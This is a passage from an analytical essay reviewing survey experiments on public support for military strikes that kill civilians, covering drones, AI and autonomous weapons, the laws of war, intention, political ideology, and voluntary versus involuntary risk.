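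They tested this in the summer of 2013 with a story about a planned attack on insurgents in Pakistan. Some respondents read about a drone strike and were told that civilians made up only 3 percent of deaths in similar strikes the year before. Others read about an equally precise attack by piloted aircraft that the insurgents could not shoot down. Two other groups read about less precise bombing, with civilians making up 35 or 50 percent of past deaths. Everyone then read that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians.

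Before hearing the outcome, respondents were much more supportive of the precise attacks. Afterwards, satisfaction fell by 0.63 points on a five-point scale among those who had read about the drone and by 0.59 among those who had read about the precise piloted aircraft. In the other two groups it rose by 0.09. This fits the idea that people are less forgiving of a precise weapon, although respondents who disliked the bombing from the start had less room to become more dissatisfied.

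The two precise attacks are unusually easy to compare because the stories gave the same information about the danger to civilians and put the pilots in almost no danger. On a four-point scale where lower numbers mean more approval, the drone scored 2.36 and the piloted aircraft 2.32, a negligible difference. But respondents wanted to pay the victims' families more after a drone strike, roughly $30,300 against $26,600. Walsh and Schulzke suspect that even a remote danger to the crew made people less generous. Some respondents may also have felt that a country owes its victims more when it risks none of its own people.

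Another of their experiments compared how concern for civilians and national security affected support for drone strikes on insurgents in Yemen. The stories varied whether the authorities were confident of avoiding civilian casualties or could not be sure that everyone they hit would be a combatant, and whether the insurgents had targeted the United States or planned to attack only within Yemen. Uncertainty about who would die reduced support more than the absence of a direct threat to Americans did, so respondents supported a careful strike on insurgents who threatened only Yemen more than a less careful one on insurgents who had targeted the United States. If people are weighing costs and benefits, then, they give civilian lives real weight. Support fell further when respondents were told that the strikes would violate international law, which suggests that some cared about rules as well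 as results.

Sagan and Valentino's 2014 experiments had similar results, but showed a much stronger bias towards Americans. In their scenario about a meeting of Taliban leaders, a large strike killed 180 more civilians than a small one. OpenGlobalRights reports that support for the large strike was over 20 percent lower when the leaders were low-ranking than when killing them would have a major effect on the war. Both versions had the same victims and chance of success, so only the value of success can explain the difference.

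Researchers usually read such experiments as tests of moral principles. *Not Just a War Theory* treats this result as support for proportionality, the principle that harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. It treats the willingness to risk some soldiers to spare a larger number of civilians as support for due care, the principle that soldiers should accept some danger to protect civilians. But a prudent respondent who gave civilians a small positive weight would respond in the same direction. She would object to killing 180 villagers for almost nothing but might accept it for a real advantage.

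Respondents accepted the deaths of villagers more readily if the villagers supported the Taliban. Prudence may explain even this result, which looks the most like hostility, because respondents may have expected the deaths to weaken the Taliban. Or they may have cared less about such people, as the previous explanation suggests. Asking respondents how they expected the strike to affect the war would help to tell these motives apart.

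### Who approves a strike

If people judged strikes only by what they achieve and the harm they do, they should find two strikes with the same outcome equally acceptable. Lushenko (2022), in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, tested something close to this with 555 Americans recruited online in March 2021. In every version of his story, "Country A" used a drone to kill a terrorist in "Country B" who had been planning an attack on it, and one civilian died. The versions differed in whether Country A used drones tactically, as a battlefield weapon, or strategically, as a pillar of its national security policy, and in whether it let its allies approve its strikes or consulted nobody. A control group read a version without either detail.

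Respondents rated the strike's moral legitimacy from 1 to 10, and the average across the experimental groups was 6.2. Tactical strikes that allies had approved scored highest, nearly a point above strikes without outside approval and almost three quarters of a point above strategic strikes that allies had approved. Respondents also held Country A more responsible for the civilian's death when it acted alone, by nearly half a point.

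These differences are hard to explain by the harm done, because it was always one civilian death. Respondents may have valued outside control for its own sake, or taken the allies' approval as a sign that somebody had checked the target. The comparison between tactical and strategic use is less clear, because the tactical Country A had few drones and preferred raids, while the strategic one had more drones than any other country and bases around the world. Respondents could have been reacting to the country's power or its resemblance to the United States rather than to how it used drones.

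Lushenko also asked respondents to explain their ratings in their own words. Most wrote about protecting soldiers or civilians, and only about eight people per group mentioned soldiers' courage. Few members of the public seem to share some philosophers' view that killing without personal risk is dishonourable. Respondents held a country that used drones on a declared battlefield with international approval about as responsible as the control group did. That does not mean they held it blameless, so Lushenko overstates the result when he writes, in a summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, that such a country can escape blame altogether.

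### Autonomous weapons and AI targeting

The drones in these experiments are remotely piloted aircraft, and a person decides when to fire. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Between the two are systems in which AI proposes targets and officers decide. Journalists have reported that the United States used AI to select targets for its 2026 air strikes on Iran, and that the strikes killed civilians.

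If people judge autonomous weapons by prudence, they will accept ones that work and keep their own soldiers safe. Early experimental evidence came from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who found that Americans supported autonomous weapons more when he described them as more effective than other weapons or as protecting US troops. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, he took this to show that context matters. *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a critic's reply on the same blog, objected that the experiment encouraged people to think about usefulness and left out moral concerns and unwanted side effects. This is a fair limit on the finding, but Horowitz still showed that military advantages can increase support. A matching experiment might show that moral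 drawbacks reduce it just as easily.

Opposition to a new weapon can also come from doubt that it will work. Horowitz and Maxey raised this possibility in an early version of *Morally Opposed?* (2020), and they argue in the published article (2026) that how stable people's attitudes are depends on why they are concerned. If autonomous weapons proved accurate, people who object because the weapons might hit the wrong person could change their minds, but people who believe a machine should never decide to kill would have no such reason to.

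The most extensive recent survey suggests that people have both kinds of concern, but that the moral one applies to a narrow range of uses. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These included recommending safe evacuation routes, identifying potential targets for air strikes, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents supported lethal uses less than non-lethal ones, and their support fell as the AI made more of the decision. In every country, they rated the fully autonomous lethal system the least appropriate.

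People who saw AI as beneficial to society were the most supportive of its military uses, followed by those who generally favoured military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy affected support mainly for the fully autonomous weapon. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses, perhaps because they thought their country could not risk going without it.

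The survey cannot show what people would think of two equally harmful attacks, because Jungherr and colleagues did not state how many people each system would kill or how well it would work. A respondent who rejected the autonomous weapon may have assumed that it would make more mistakes. The six uses also differ in more than lethality and autonomy. Choosing an evacuation route, for instance, sounds like saving lives.

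American polling shows a similar reluctance to deploy AI weapons. In a February 2026 survey of 1,976 adults, 49 percent favoured researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them and only 21 percent favoured deployment, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Practical caution could explain the preference for research without deployment as well as objection in principle could. People who fear their country's rivals may want the technology in reserve, and people who distrust an untested weapon have good reason to want it studied first.

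In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues varied what they told respondents in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about the risk of hitting the wrong target. People in all four countries responded to this information in similar ways, although Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall. Earlier experiments had often used terrorists as the enemy, which might have inflated support. Rosendorf and colleagues compared a terrorist group with an aggressive state and found no significant difference in support. People's views thus depended on the risk of error rather than on which of these enemies was targeted, much as the prudence view would predict.

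Another experiment suggests that people care about the weapon used as well as the results. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) randomly varied a strike's weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian casualties in a conjoint experiment with American respondents. Casualties had the strongest influence and effectiveness mattered too, but respondents still strongly preferred some types of weapon to others even with these facts taken into account. If autonomous weapons provoke the same kind of reaction, better accuracy will reduce opposition to them without ending it.

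When Walsh and Schulzke described strikes with equal danger to civilians and practically no danger to pilots, approval was the same whether or not the aircraft had a crew. It is unsettled whether people would be equally indifferent to removing the human from the decision to strike. The word "AI", like "drone", also leads people to make assumptions about a strike. Some may expect greater accuracy, and others may think of chatbots that make things up.

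Researchers could adapt the proposed weather experiment to test this. In the new story, a pilot controls an army's drones remotely unless the enemy jams the radio link, in which case the drones select targets on their own. The story would give both cases the same chance of success and the same expected civilian deaths, with no danger to soldiers in either. Any difference in support would then be good evidence that the machine's role matters in itself.

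Such an experiment should also vary who the civilians are, which the main studies of drones and autonomous weapons have not done. The victims in Walsh and Schulzke's experiments were always foreign, and Rosendorf and colleagues varied the enemy but not the civilians. It is therefore unknown whether AI changes the weight people give to foreign lives. Some campaigners think it does. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, quotes a warning from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that remote weapons reduce their targets "to data points". If they are right, AI would lower *w* as well as *S* in the formula, and support for AI strikes over piloted ones should rise more when the civilians are foreign than when they are compatriots.

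Civilian uses of AI seldom have an equivalent of the soldier whom the public wants to keep out of danger. A driverless lorry comes closest, since it removes the driver from danger and leaves other road users exposed, but the public has no particular reason to put the driver's life before the lives of those road users. A welfare algorithm doesn't protect any official from injury, so a prudent public would have to judge it by its accuracy and savings. Voters who never claim benefits might then accept many wrongful rejections, because they share in the savings and claimants bear the errors.

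## The view that people apply general rules about harming civilians

Many people would oppose bombing a hospital even if it shortened a war, because they think some ways of harming civilians are wrong whatever they achieve. Someone who only weighs harms against benefits could approve if it shortened the war enough. On the view that people apply general rules, the public judges a strike mainly by whether the army aimed at civilians and whether it could have avoided killing them. These rules don't depend on the victims' nationality, so they should protect a foreign bystander as well as a compatriot.

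The view comes in two forms. In the legal form, people's preferences match the laws of war, perhaps because human rights campaigns and official talk of lawful strikes have taught them what armies may do. In the moral form, people apply everyday intuitions, such as the belief that running someone over on purpose is worse than hitting them after skidding on ice.

According to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, Stephen Roblin's dissertation distinguishes a "tribal public" that cares less about foreigners, a "strategic public" that judges wars by whether they are prudent, and a "legal public" that has absorbed international humanitarian law. Roblin argues instead for a "moral public", whose concern for foreign victims comes from innate intuitions and depends little on legal education.

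The legal form is easier to test because the laws of war are specific. Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may attack only combatants and military objects. The rule of necessity requires them to keep unintended civilian deaths as low as possible, and the rule of proportionality forbids attacks that would kill too many civilians relative to the military gain. These rules apply to both sides, regardless of which had the better reason to fight.

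### Choosing attacks and strategies

Dill and Schubiger tested whether Americans' preferences follow these rules. Their 3,000 respondents each read about the invasion of Esor, then chose one option from each of five pairs of attacks and five pairs of overall war strategies. The stories and options never mentioned law or morality, and a question about international law came only at the end of the survey.

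Each attack had one of five targets: a civilian member of Esor's government, a military commander, a power plant serving homes, a power plant serving a military base, or a radio station. The attacks also varied in how much they would contribute to victory, how many civilians they would probably kill, and what those civilians did for Esor's war effort. Some did nothing, some produced food for the troops and some worked in munitions factories. The strategies varied in casualties among US troops, Esor's troops and Esor's civilians, in economic cost and in the likelihood of winning.

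| Change in the option | Change in how often respondents chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Attacks** | |
| Military power plant instead of civilian official | +10.1 |
| Military commander instead of civilian official | +7.5 |
| Radio station instead of civilian official | +2.6 |
| Very high instead of low contribution to victory | +19.6 |
| About 2,000 civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −30.9 |
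| Civilians vital to the war effort instead of uninvolved | no clear effect |
| **Strategies** | |
| 200,000 US military casualties instead of 200 | −32.5 |
| 3,000,000 civilian casualties instead of 3,000 | about −20 |
| 80% instead of 40% likelihood of winning | +12.9 |
| Yearly cost of 36% instead of 1% of GDP | −7.8 |

The preference for military targets is the best evidence for a rule. The survey stated each attack's value and death toll separately, so a purely prudent respondent had little reason to care whether the target was a commander or a civilian official. Some respondents may have doubted that killing an official would achieve as much as the survey said, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole preference. Still, the law would treat whether the target was military as the most important consideration, and respondents gave much more weight to the number of deaths.

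Civilians' contribution to the war made no clear difference to respondents' judgments, which counts against reductive individualism, the leading philosophical theory of killing in war. The theory holds that a munitions worker who helps an unjust war has lost some of her protection from harm, whereas international law protects her until she takes up arms. In the forced choice, respondents sided with the law. In the ratings, they judged an attack 0.02 more acceptable, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the civilians did vital war work. The result is compatible with Roblin's theory, because ordinary people may regard anyone without a weapon as a bystander.

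The war's cause had a similarly limited effect. Respondents supported attacks more when terrorists in Esor were about to strike the United States, but the features they looked for in an attack changed little. This is consistent with the law, under which a good reason for going to war doesn't loosen the rules for fighting it.

Dill and Schubiger found no clear support for proportionality. They expected civilian deaths to reduce support less when an attack contributed more to victory, and this did not happen. But people can weigh deaths against military gains without showing that pattern. In the formula for a prudent public, each civilian death subtracts *w* regardless of the target's value, but a more valuable target still justifies more deaths. So the result doesn't contradict Sagan and Valentino's finding that Americans accept more Afghan deaths to kill more important Taliban leaders.

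Few respondents could have been applying legal rules they had consciously learned. Only 7 percent said they knew a lot about what international law requires in war, while 45 percent knew that such rules existed but not what they were, and 22 percent had never heard of them. Dill and Schubiger suggest that people may have absorbed the rules from public debate. The innate intuitions Roblin describes would also explain the respondents' answers. If public debate is the source, people who hear more legal argument about war should follow the rules more closely, which researchers could test.

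### When soldiers' lives are at stake

No US soldiers were in danger in the attack experiment, since planned air attacks seldom put them at risk. The strategies did endanger soldiers, and there their safety overwhelmed the rules. Raising US casualties from 200 to 20,000 reduced support by about as much as raising civilian casualties from 3,000 to 3,000,000. Dividing one increase by the other gives

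$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000-3{,}000}{20{,}000-200}\approx 151$$

or about 150 foreign civilians for each American soldier. This figure is easy to misread, because respondents plainly did not count casualties one by one. In the attack experiment, a mere 2,000 civilian deaths had cost an attack 31 points. People seem to have reacted to orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase lowered support by about 10 points for soldiers and 7 for civilians, which is a much smaller discount. Survey answers about very large numbers therefore can't tell us how many foreigners a respondent would trade for one compatriot.

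Concern for soldiers also differs from a general wish to win. The likelihood of victory had a much smaller effect than US casualties, and a better chance of winning did not make respondents more willing to lose soldiers. If the same holds for AI weapons, the public is likely to pay more attention to rules about civilians when an army sends machines instead of soldiers, because the concern for soldiers that usually overrides those rules no longer applies.

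### Aversion to civilian deaths in Britain and the United States

If people apply the legal rule that armies must minimise civilian deaths, their support for military action should fall as deaths rise, whoever the victims are. Johns and Davies, in *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*, tested this in four vignette experiments in early 2010. They ran two in both the United States and Britain and two in Britain only, with samples of about 1,900 to 2,600 people.

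The first story described air strikes on weapons facilities in an unnamed country that was planning to attack its neighbours. Higher death tolls reduced support for the strikes among both Americans and Britons. Americans' overall support depended more on the country's main religion, and Britons' on its system of government, but neither feature changed how much the death toll affected support.

The second story was about air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. Support fell noticeably when expected deaths rose from 50 to 500, and again from 5,000 to 50,000, but changed little between 500 and 5,000. Calling the victims "ordinary" Iranians instead of civilian casualties did not affect average support, and stressing their innocence did not affect it in Britain. Respondents reacted to the deaths in much the same way whether the strikes would delay the programme by one year or ten.

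In the third experiment, Britons read a newspaper report of a strike that had killed either 10 or 100 civilians, with a short account of one victim. The higher number made the strike seem less justified but not significantly more uncomfortable to read about. Details of the victim affected people's discomfort but not their judgement of the strike.

In the fourth experiment, some Britons learned how many of their own soldiers would die in an intervention, and others learned how many foreign civilians would. At 5 or 10 deaths, support for the intervention did not depend on who the victims were. As the toll rose towards 5,000, support fell faster when the victims were soldiers. It dropped by 0.09 points for each step up a ten-step scale of deaths, compared with about 0.05 for civilians, although the difference was only marginally significant. Respondents were no more averse to civilian deaths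 when the intervention was meant to stop human rights abuses than when it was meant to protect oil supplies.

Johns and Davies conclude that people weigh costs and benefits, because the number of deaths mattered more than sympathy. Someone who weighs them should accept more deaths for a longer delay to Iran's programme only if she values the delay, and respondents did value it. As with Dill and Schubiger's result on proportionality, the lack of an interaction between deaths and delay is compatible with people simply adding the two effects together. We would also expect it from people who follow a rule to spare civilians where possible, so these experiments show that people are averse to civilian deaths but don't show why.

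### Rules in principle and in difficult choices

When asked directly, most Americans endorse a nearly absolute rule. In the YouGov poll reported by OpenGlobalRights, James Ron, Howard Lavine and Shannon Golden asked whether people agreed that "The US should not use airstrikes if it means killing innocent civilians". Almost two thirds of the general sample agreed, but only 26 percent of those who had voted for Donald Trump in the 2016 primaries did.

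The researchers then gave Trump supporters different arguments against such strikes. Telling them that military leaders opposed the strikes increased opposition by 12 percent, compared with 5 percent for appealing to international norms and treaties and 4 percent for citing human rights organisations.

Agreement with the statement probably overstates how firmly people hold the rule, because the word "innocent" evokes sympathy and the question gave no downside to forgoing the strikes. The same limitation applies to a UMass Amherst survey in which 83 percent of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area populated by civilians.

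People answer very differently when they face a hard choice. In Sagan and Valentino's Iran survey, some respondents could save 20,000 US soldiers with an air strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. As they recall in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, 56 percent preferred the strike when it was nuclear and 67 percent when it was conventional. They call the public's commitment to sparing civilians "shallow". Carpenter and Montgomery drew a more hopeful conclusion from their own version of the survey. Both could be partly right, since a person can sincerely believe that targeting civilians is wrong and still accept it when the alternative is 20,000 dead compatriots.

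The 11-point gap between the nuclear and the conventional strike also suggests a rule about weapons, because both strikes caused the same number of deaths. Allison, Herzog and Sukin studied such rules in a conjoint experiment with 1,046 Americans in January 2023. Respondents liked cyber attacks best, followed in order by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often chose a strike with a favoured weapon over a more effective or less deadly one. But according to Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, people preferred strikes with fewer casualties even when these were less likely to succeed.

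The researchers think that people judge weapons by category, using general ideas about which kinds are brutal or indiscriminate. Some of the aversion might also be prudent, because respondents may fear fallout or retaliation that the survey did not mention. The survey did not include AI weapons, but if people reason by category, their acceptance of an AI weapon will depend partly on whether it reminds them of a cyber attack or of a weapon that kills indiscriminately.

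### Whether the army meant to kill civilians

Intention matters in most people's everyday morality, and Roblin found that it also matters in their judgments of war. His dissertation reports six survey experiments, two of them on nationally representative samples, that described civilian deaths as accidental, foreseeable or intentional. Inkstick reports that support for the use of force was highest when the deaths were accidental, lower when they were foreseeable and lowest when they were intentional. The drop in support was smaller when the force was militarily effective, but it did not disappear.

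Two events from America's wars in Iraq fit this pattern. In 1991, US aircraft hit a bunker in Amiriyah and killed several hundred civilians, many of them children. One poll found that 92 percent of Americans had heard about it, yet support for the war did not fall, according to the research that Johns and Davies review. Support for the later war fell sharply in 2004, after CBS broadcast photographs of US soldiers abusing detainees in Abu Ghraib prison. Far fewer people were harmed in the prison, but the cruelty was obviously deliberate, whereas US forces could describe the bunker as a command post. The comparison is only suggestive, because the second war was already going badly and seeing photographs of the abuse may itself have affected opinion.

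Other experiments have found that intention makes little difference. In Sagan and Valentino's 2014 study, Americans were no less willing to choose a large strike on an Afghan village when it would deliberately hit civilian homes. Dill, Sagan and Valentino extended this research to Britain, France and Israel in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022). They conclude that categorical prohibitions, including the one on targeting civilians, have little effect on opinion in any of the four countries, although support declines as collateral deaths rise.

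Differences in design could explain much of the conflict. The 2014 story compared deaths the army foresaw with deaths it intended, since the large strike was expected to kill 500 villagers in every version. Roblin also included a version in which the deaths were accidental. If most of his effect comes from the difference between accidental and foreseeable deaths, the two sets of results barely conflict. Separate figures for accidental versus foreseeable deaths and for foreseeable versus intended deaths would settle this.

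According to OpenGlobalRights, the deliberate strike in 2014 had an added benefit because it would "send a strong signal" to other villages. Some respondents may have disliked the intention but welcomed the deterrent, leaving average support unchanged. A cleaner test would have the army kill civilians on purpose without any added military benefit, though respondents might find that story hard to believe.

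Respondents may also have ignored what the story told them about intent. Allison, Herzog and Sukin cite research by Traven and colleagues in which Americans tended to assume that high levels of collateral damage were intentional. Psychologists have found the same tendency outside war, where people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good. Someone who reads that an army knowingly killed 500 villagers may already think it meant to, in which case being told so would not change their judgment.

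Finally, people may judge harm differently in war. Watkins and Laham's *The influence of war on moral judgments about harm*, which Dill and Schubiger cite, compared wartime and peacetime attitudes and found that people pay less attention to intention in war. If so, Roblin's effect should be larger for harm in civilian life, including harm from AI.

Victims of attacks care about intention too. Dill's *Distinction, Necessity, and Proportionality* (2019) draws on 87 interviews with Afghan victims of coalition attacks. Those who believed the coalition had harmed them unintentionally and out of necessity described the attack as more legitimate than other victims did, and tended to blame other parties to the war at least in part. These beliefs were not randomly assigned, though, and Afghans who already resented the coalition may have been quicker to suspect it of killing on purpose.

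Whether people apply a rule against harming civilians also depends on whether they know the victim is a civilian. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,204 participants about a pilot who could bomb a dangerous enemy only by also killing a bystander. Few people endorsed the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian. More than twice as many did when nobody knew who the bystander was, although an unidentified person near a target may well be a civilian. An AI system that gives only a probability that someone is a combatant would leave many victims unidentified in this way, and so less protected by the rule.

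In civilian life, harm from AI is rarely deliberate but often foreseeable. A company that has tested its autonomous vehicles over millions of miles can estimate how many pedestrians they will kill in a year, without knowing which ones. A welfare agency can measure how often its algorithm rejects people who are entitled to benefits. If Roblin's pattern carries over, people would tolerate these errors less once they learned that somebody had predicted them. This would be perverse when the machine makes fewer errors than the people it replaces, because it would reward organisations for not measuring the harm.

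### Political ideology and acceptable deaths

If everyone followed the same rules, people should roughly agree on how many civilian deaths are acceptable, but conservatives accept more than liberals do. *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler, 2025) reports six studies of this gap in Israel and the United States. In most of them, a country under attack prepared to strike the enemy's military headquarters in a populated area, and participants gave the highest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable. Every war was one of self-defence, so their answers could not reflect doubts about whether the war itself was just.

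The gap remained when participants imagined themselves as outside observers with no stake in the war. It was linked to concerns about protecting people from harm and treating them fairly, which psychologists call individualising moral foundations and which people on the right endorsed less strongly. People on the right also valued loyalty and authority more, but this did not explain the gap. Conservatives' higher numbers may therefore reflect a weaker general aversion to civilian deaths, and need not come from attachment to their own country.

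Party conformity does not seem to be the main cause either. In the last study, the researchers showed participants data suggesting that their political group either accepted or opposed civilian casualties. Petrova reports that this changed what participants believed about their group but not the number of deaths they accepted themselves. However, *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not* warns that asking people directly how many deaths they would accept may lead them to give a socially desirable answer, and if liberals feel more pressure to name a low figure, the real gap is smaller than their answers suggest.

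Ideology may also matter only for people who see the issue in moral terms. In *When ideology matters*, Reifen Tagar, Morgan and colleagues surveyed 119 Jewish Israelis just after a war with Palestinians. Among people who held their positions on the conflict without moral conviction, left and right hardly differed in accepting collateral damage. The sample was small, but the result suggests that moral rules do not guide everyone equally.

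### How general rules could allow a discount on foreigners

The experiment in *Weighing Lives in War* found that Americans accepted collateral deaths more readily when the victims were foreign. General rules by themselves give no reason to discount foreign deaths, but defenders of the rules can reply that they limit favouritism without forbidding it. The law bans attacks aimed at civilians, but it permits some deaths as a side effect and leaves open how much danger soldiers must accept to prevent them. A respondent could therefore refuse to bomb any village on purpose and still accept 20 collateral Afghan deaths where she would accept only five American ones.

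This reply fits Dill and Schubiger's results well. Respondents spared civilians and preferred military targets when no Americans were in danger, but mostly protected soldiers when soldiers' lives were at stake. The reply also explains why Johns and Davies found no difference between soldiers and foreign civilians at very low death tolls, when respondents had little need to choose between concern for one group and concern for the other.

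But the reply mostly describes the discount without explaining it. Something other than the rules, whether a sense of duty or indifference to outsiders, must lead respondents to use their freedom to favour compatriots. Dill and colleagues found that a preference for compatriots over foreign civilians and a desire for retribution both helped to explain why individuals differed. In Ron, Lavine and Golden's survey, people who most wanted to restrict immigration were 25 percent more supportive of air strikes that kill civilians than those with the opposite views. The gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats was only 12 percent.

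A rule about responsibility also cannot explain why Americans in 2014 were more willing to accept the deaths of villagers who sympathised with the Taliban. A munitions worker does far more for the enemy than a sympathiser does, yet munitions work made almost no difference to the answers of Dill and Schubiger's respondents. Hostility, or a hope of weakening the Taliban, explains the 2014 answers better.

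An experiment could test how far rules limit the discount on foreign deaths by varying both the victims' nationality and whether the army meant to kill them. If people treat the ban on deliberate killing as a limit on favouritism, they should care less about nationality when the army kills on purpose than when it kills by accident. The same design would work for autonomous vehicles. Americans might tolerate more accidental deaths in a foreign city than in their own, but object just as strongly in both places to a company that knowingly left a fatal defect unrepaired.

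## The view that what matters is whether people chose the risk

A rock climber and a villager living below an unsafe dam may run the same risk of dying this year, but only the climber chose it. Many people would want the government to act only for the villager. On this view, people care more about whether those at risk agreed to it than about which country they come from. They would therefore accept the deaths of compatriots who had agreed to a danger more readily than the deaths of foreigners who were never asked.

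### Starr's thousandfold ratio

The American engineer Chauncey Starr put a number on the idea in an article in *Science* in 1969. He did not ask anyone's opinion. He assumed that society had already reached a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies, so that accident records reveal what people find acceptable. For several activities, he estimated the risk of death and the benefit per person in dollars. He then plotted risk against benefit, with one curve for voluntary activities and another for involuntary ones. On both curves, the accepted risk *R* rose with roughly the third power of the benefit *B*:

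$$R_{\text{voluntary}}=kB^{3},\qquad R_{\text{involuntary}}=\frac{kB^{3}}{1000}$$

Here *k* is a constant. Because the curves lay about three orders of magnitude apart, Starr concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, re-examined Starr's data and found that the curve for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. Counting driving and flying as involuntary is also odd, since most drivers and air passengers could choose not to travel.

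When Otway and Cohen dropped natural hazards and let a computer fit the curves, voluntary risk rose with the power 1.8 of the benefit and involuntary risk with about the sixth power. The ratio between them is then no longer constant:

$$\frac{R_{\text{voluntary}}}{R_{\text{involuntary}}}\propto\frac{B^{1.8}}{B^{6}}=B^{-4.2}$$

Doubling the benefit would divide the ratio by about 18, and people would accept both kinds of risk equally where the curves cross. Otway and Cohen thought that so few points could not support any curve and that any ratio taken from them was speculative, so they did not offer this as a better law.

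The benefits were just as uncertain. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen got a figure nearer $100 from the output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries. Under Starr's rule, acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so a tenfold cut in benefit means a thousandfold cut in acceptable risk. Using $100 would therefore move electric power from the involuntary curve to the voluntary one, and the gap between them would disappear for that technology.

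Otway and Cohen rejected the numerical estimate, but they still thought that personal control and the possibility of avoiding a risk play an important part in making it acceptable.

### Benefit, control and dread

Even an accurate ratio would not show that people value choice itself. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, describe a simple model of risk-taking in which a person weighs an activity's perceived benefit *V* against its perceived risk *R*, multiplied by her personal aversion to risk *b*. She takes part when

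$$V > bR$$

Suppose 100 people consider climbing a dangerous mountain, and only five would enjoy it enough to satisfy this condition. Those five climb and the other 95 stay at home. If a government forced all 100 up the mountain, the risk to each would be the same, but 95 of them would be worse off. Voluntary activities can therefore have high death rates simply because they attract the people who benefit most. An unsigned *Note on Starr's analysis* adds that some activities have "thrill values", meaning that the danger is part of the attraction. It also discusses how well people understand the risks they take. A smoker who underestimates the danger, for example, has not really accepted it.

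Choice is also a matter of degree. Starr found that miners' accident rates rose with their wages, as if they were accepting more danger for more pay. Otway and Cohen replied that most of a miner's wage pays for ordinary work, and that larger coal mines generally paid more although they had fewer accidents. Even if miners do accept danger for pay, a miner with no other job available chooses it less freely than a skier does. The same is true of a claimant who submits to a welfare algorithm because she needs the money.

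In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants said whether each one was too risky and, if so, how many times safer it should be. They also rated each risk on nine characteristics, including how voluntary, controllable, new and potentially catastrophic it was.

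The ratings varied along two dimensions. The researchers called one "dread risk", for dangers that are catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level, and the other "unknown risk", for dangers that are new, delayed and poorly understood. Involuntary risks belonged with the unknown ones. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 with 83 Americans, eight of whom they excluded for not reading the instructions. They found the same two dimensions, but lack of choice and lack of control now contributed more to dread.

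The effect of choice is hard to isolate in surveys about real technologies. In the early surveys, people rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale, including choice, control, dread and familiarity. Those who wanted it to be safer could have been reacting to any of these.

The surveys also cast doubt on Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with. In 2013, participants wanted motor vehicles to be about five to eight times safer. But other figures from the same study look implausible. For example, participants apparently wanted skiing to be about seven to twelve times safer but smoking hardly safer at all. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether people demand less safety when a risk is voluntary.

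### Consent to a military rescue

To separate the effect of choice from the effects of benefit, control and dread, an experiment must vary consent and hold the consequences fixed. Dill and colleagues did this in their conjoint experiment on the Braam, the invented minority threatened with ethnic cleansing. They wanted to know whether local consent affects public support for a war. American leaders often claim that a country's people will welcome US forces, as Vice President Dick Cheney did before the invasion of Iraq.

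They started from a dispute among philosophers. Most think that using force to rescue someone requires that person's consent, because rescuing people against their will is paternalistic. Some of these philosophers think consent is always necessary, while others think it is necessary only when the rescue would harm the person. For instance, if saving a man's life means breaking his arm, he should decide whether to accept that. Consent might also matter because a rescue is more likely to succeed if the people in danger cooperate.

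The table shows how support changed when each feature of a rescue strategy moved from its lowest to its highest value.

| Change in the strategy | Chance of being chosen (percentage points) | Rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all instead of almost none of the Braam consent | +19 | +0.12 |
| 95% instead of 50% chance of success | +19 | +0.08 |
| About 2,000 Braam deaths instead of none | −24 | −0.11 |
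| About 2,000 deaths in the ethnic majority instead of none | −22 | −0.10 |

Near-unanimous consent thus helped a strategy as much as near-certain success did. Respondents already knew the chance of success and the expected deaths, so they had little reason to treat consent as a clue to either. The effect of near-unanimous consent also grew as the chance of success rose from 50 to 65 and 80 percent, then weakened at 95 percent. If respondents had treated consent as a clue, it should have mattered most when success was doubtful.

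Dill and colleagues then looked only at strategies that would kill no civilians in either group. Consent still increased support, which contradicts the idea that consent matters only when a rescue would kill civilians. They conclude that Americans care about consent on principle.

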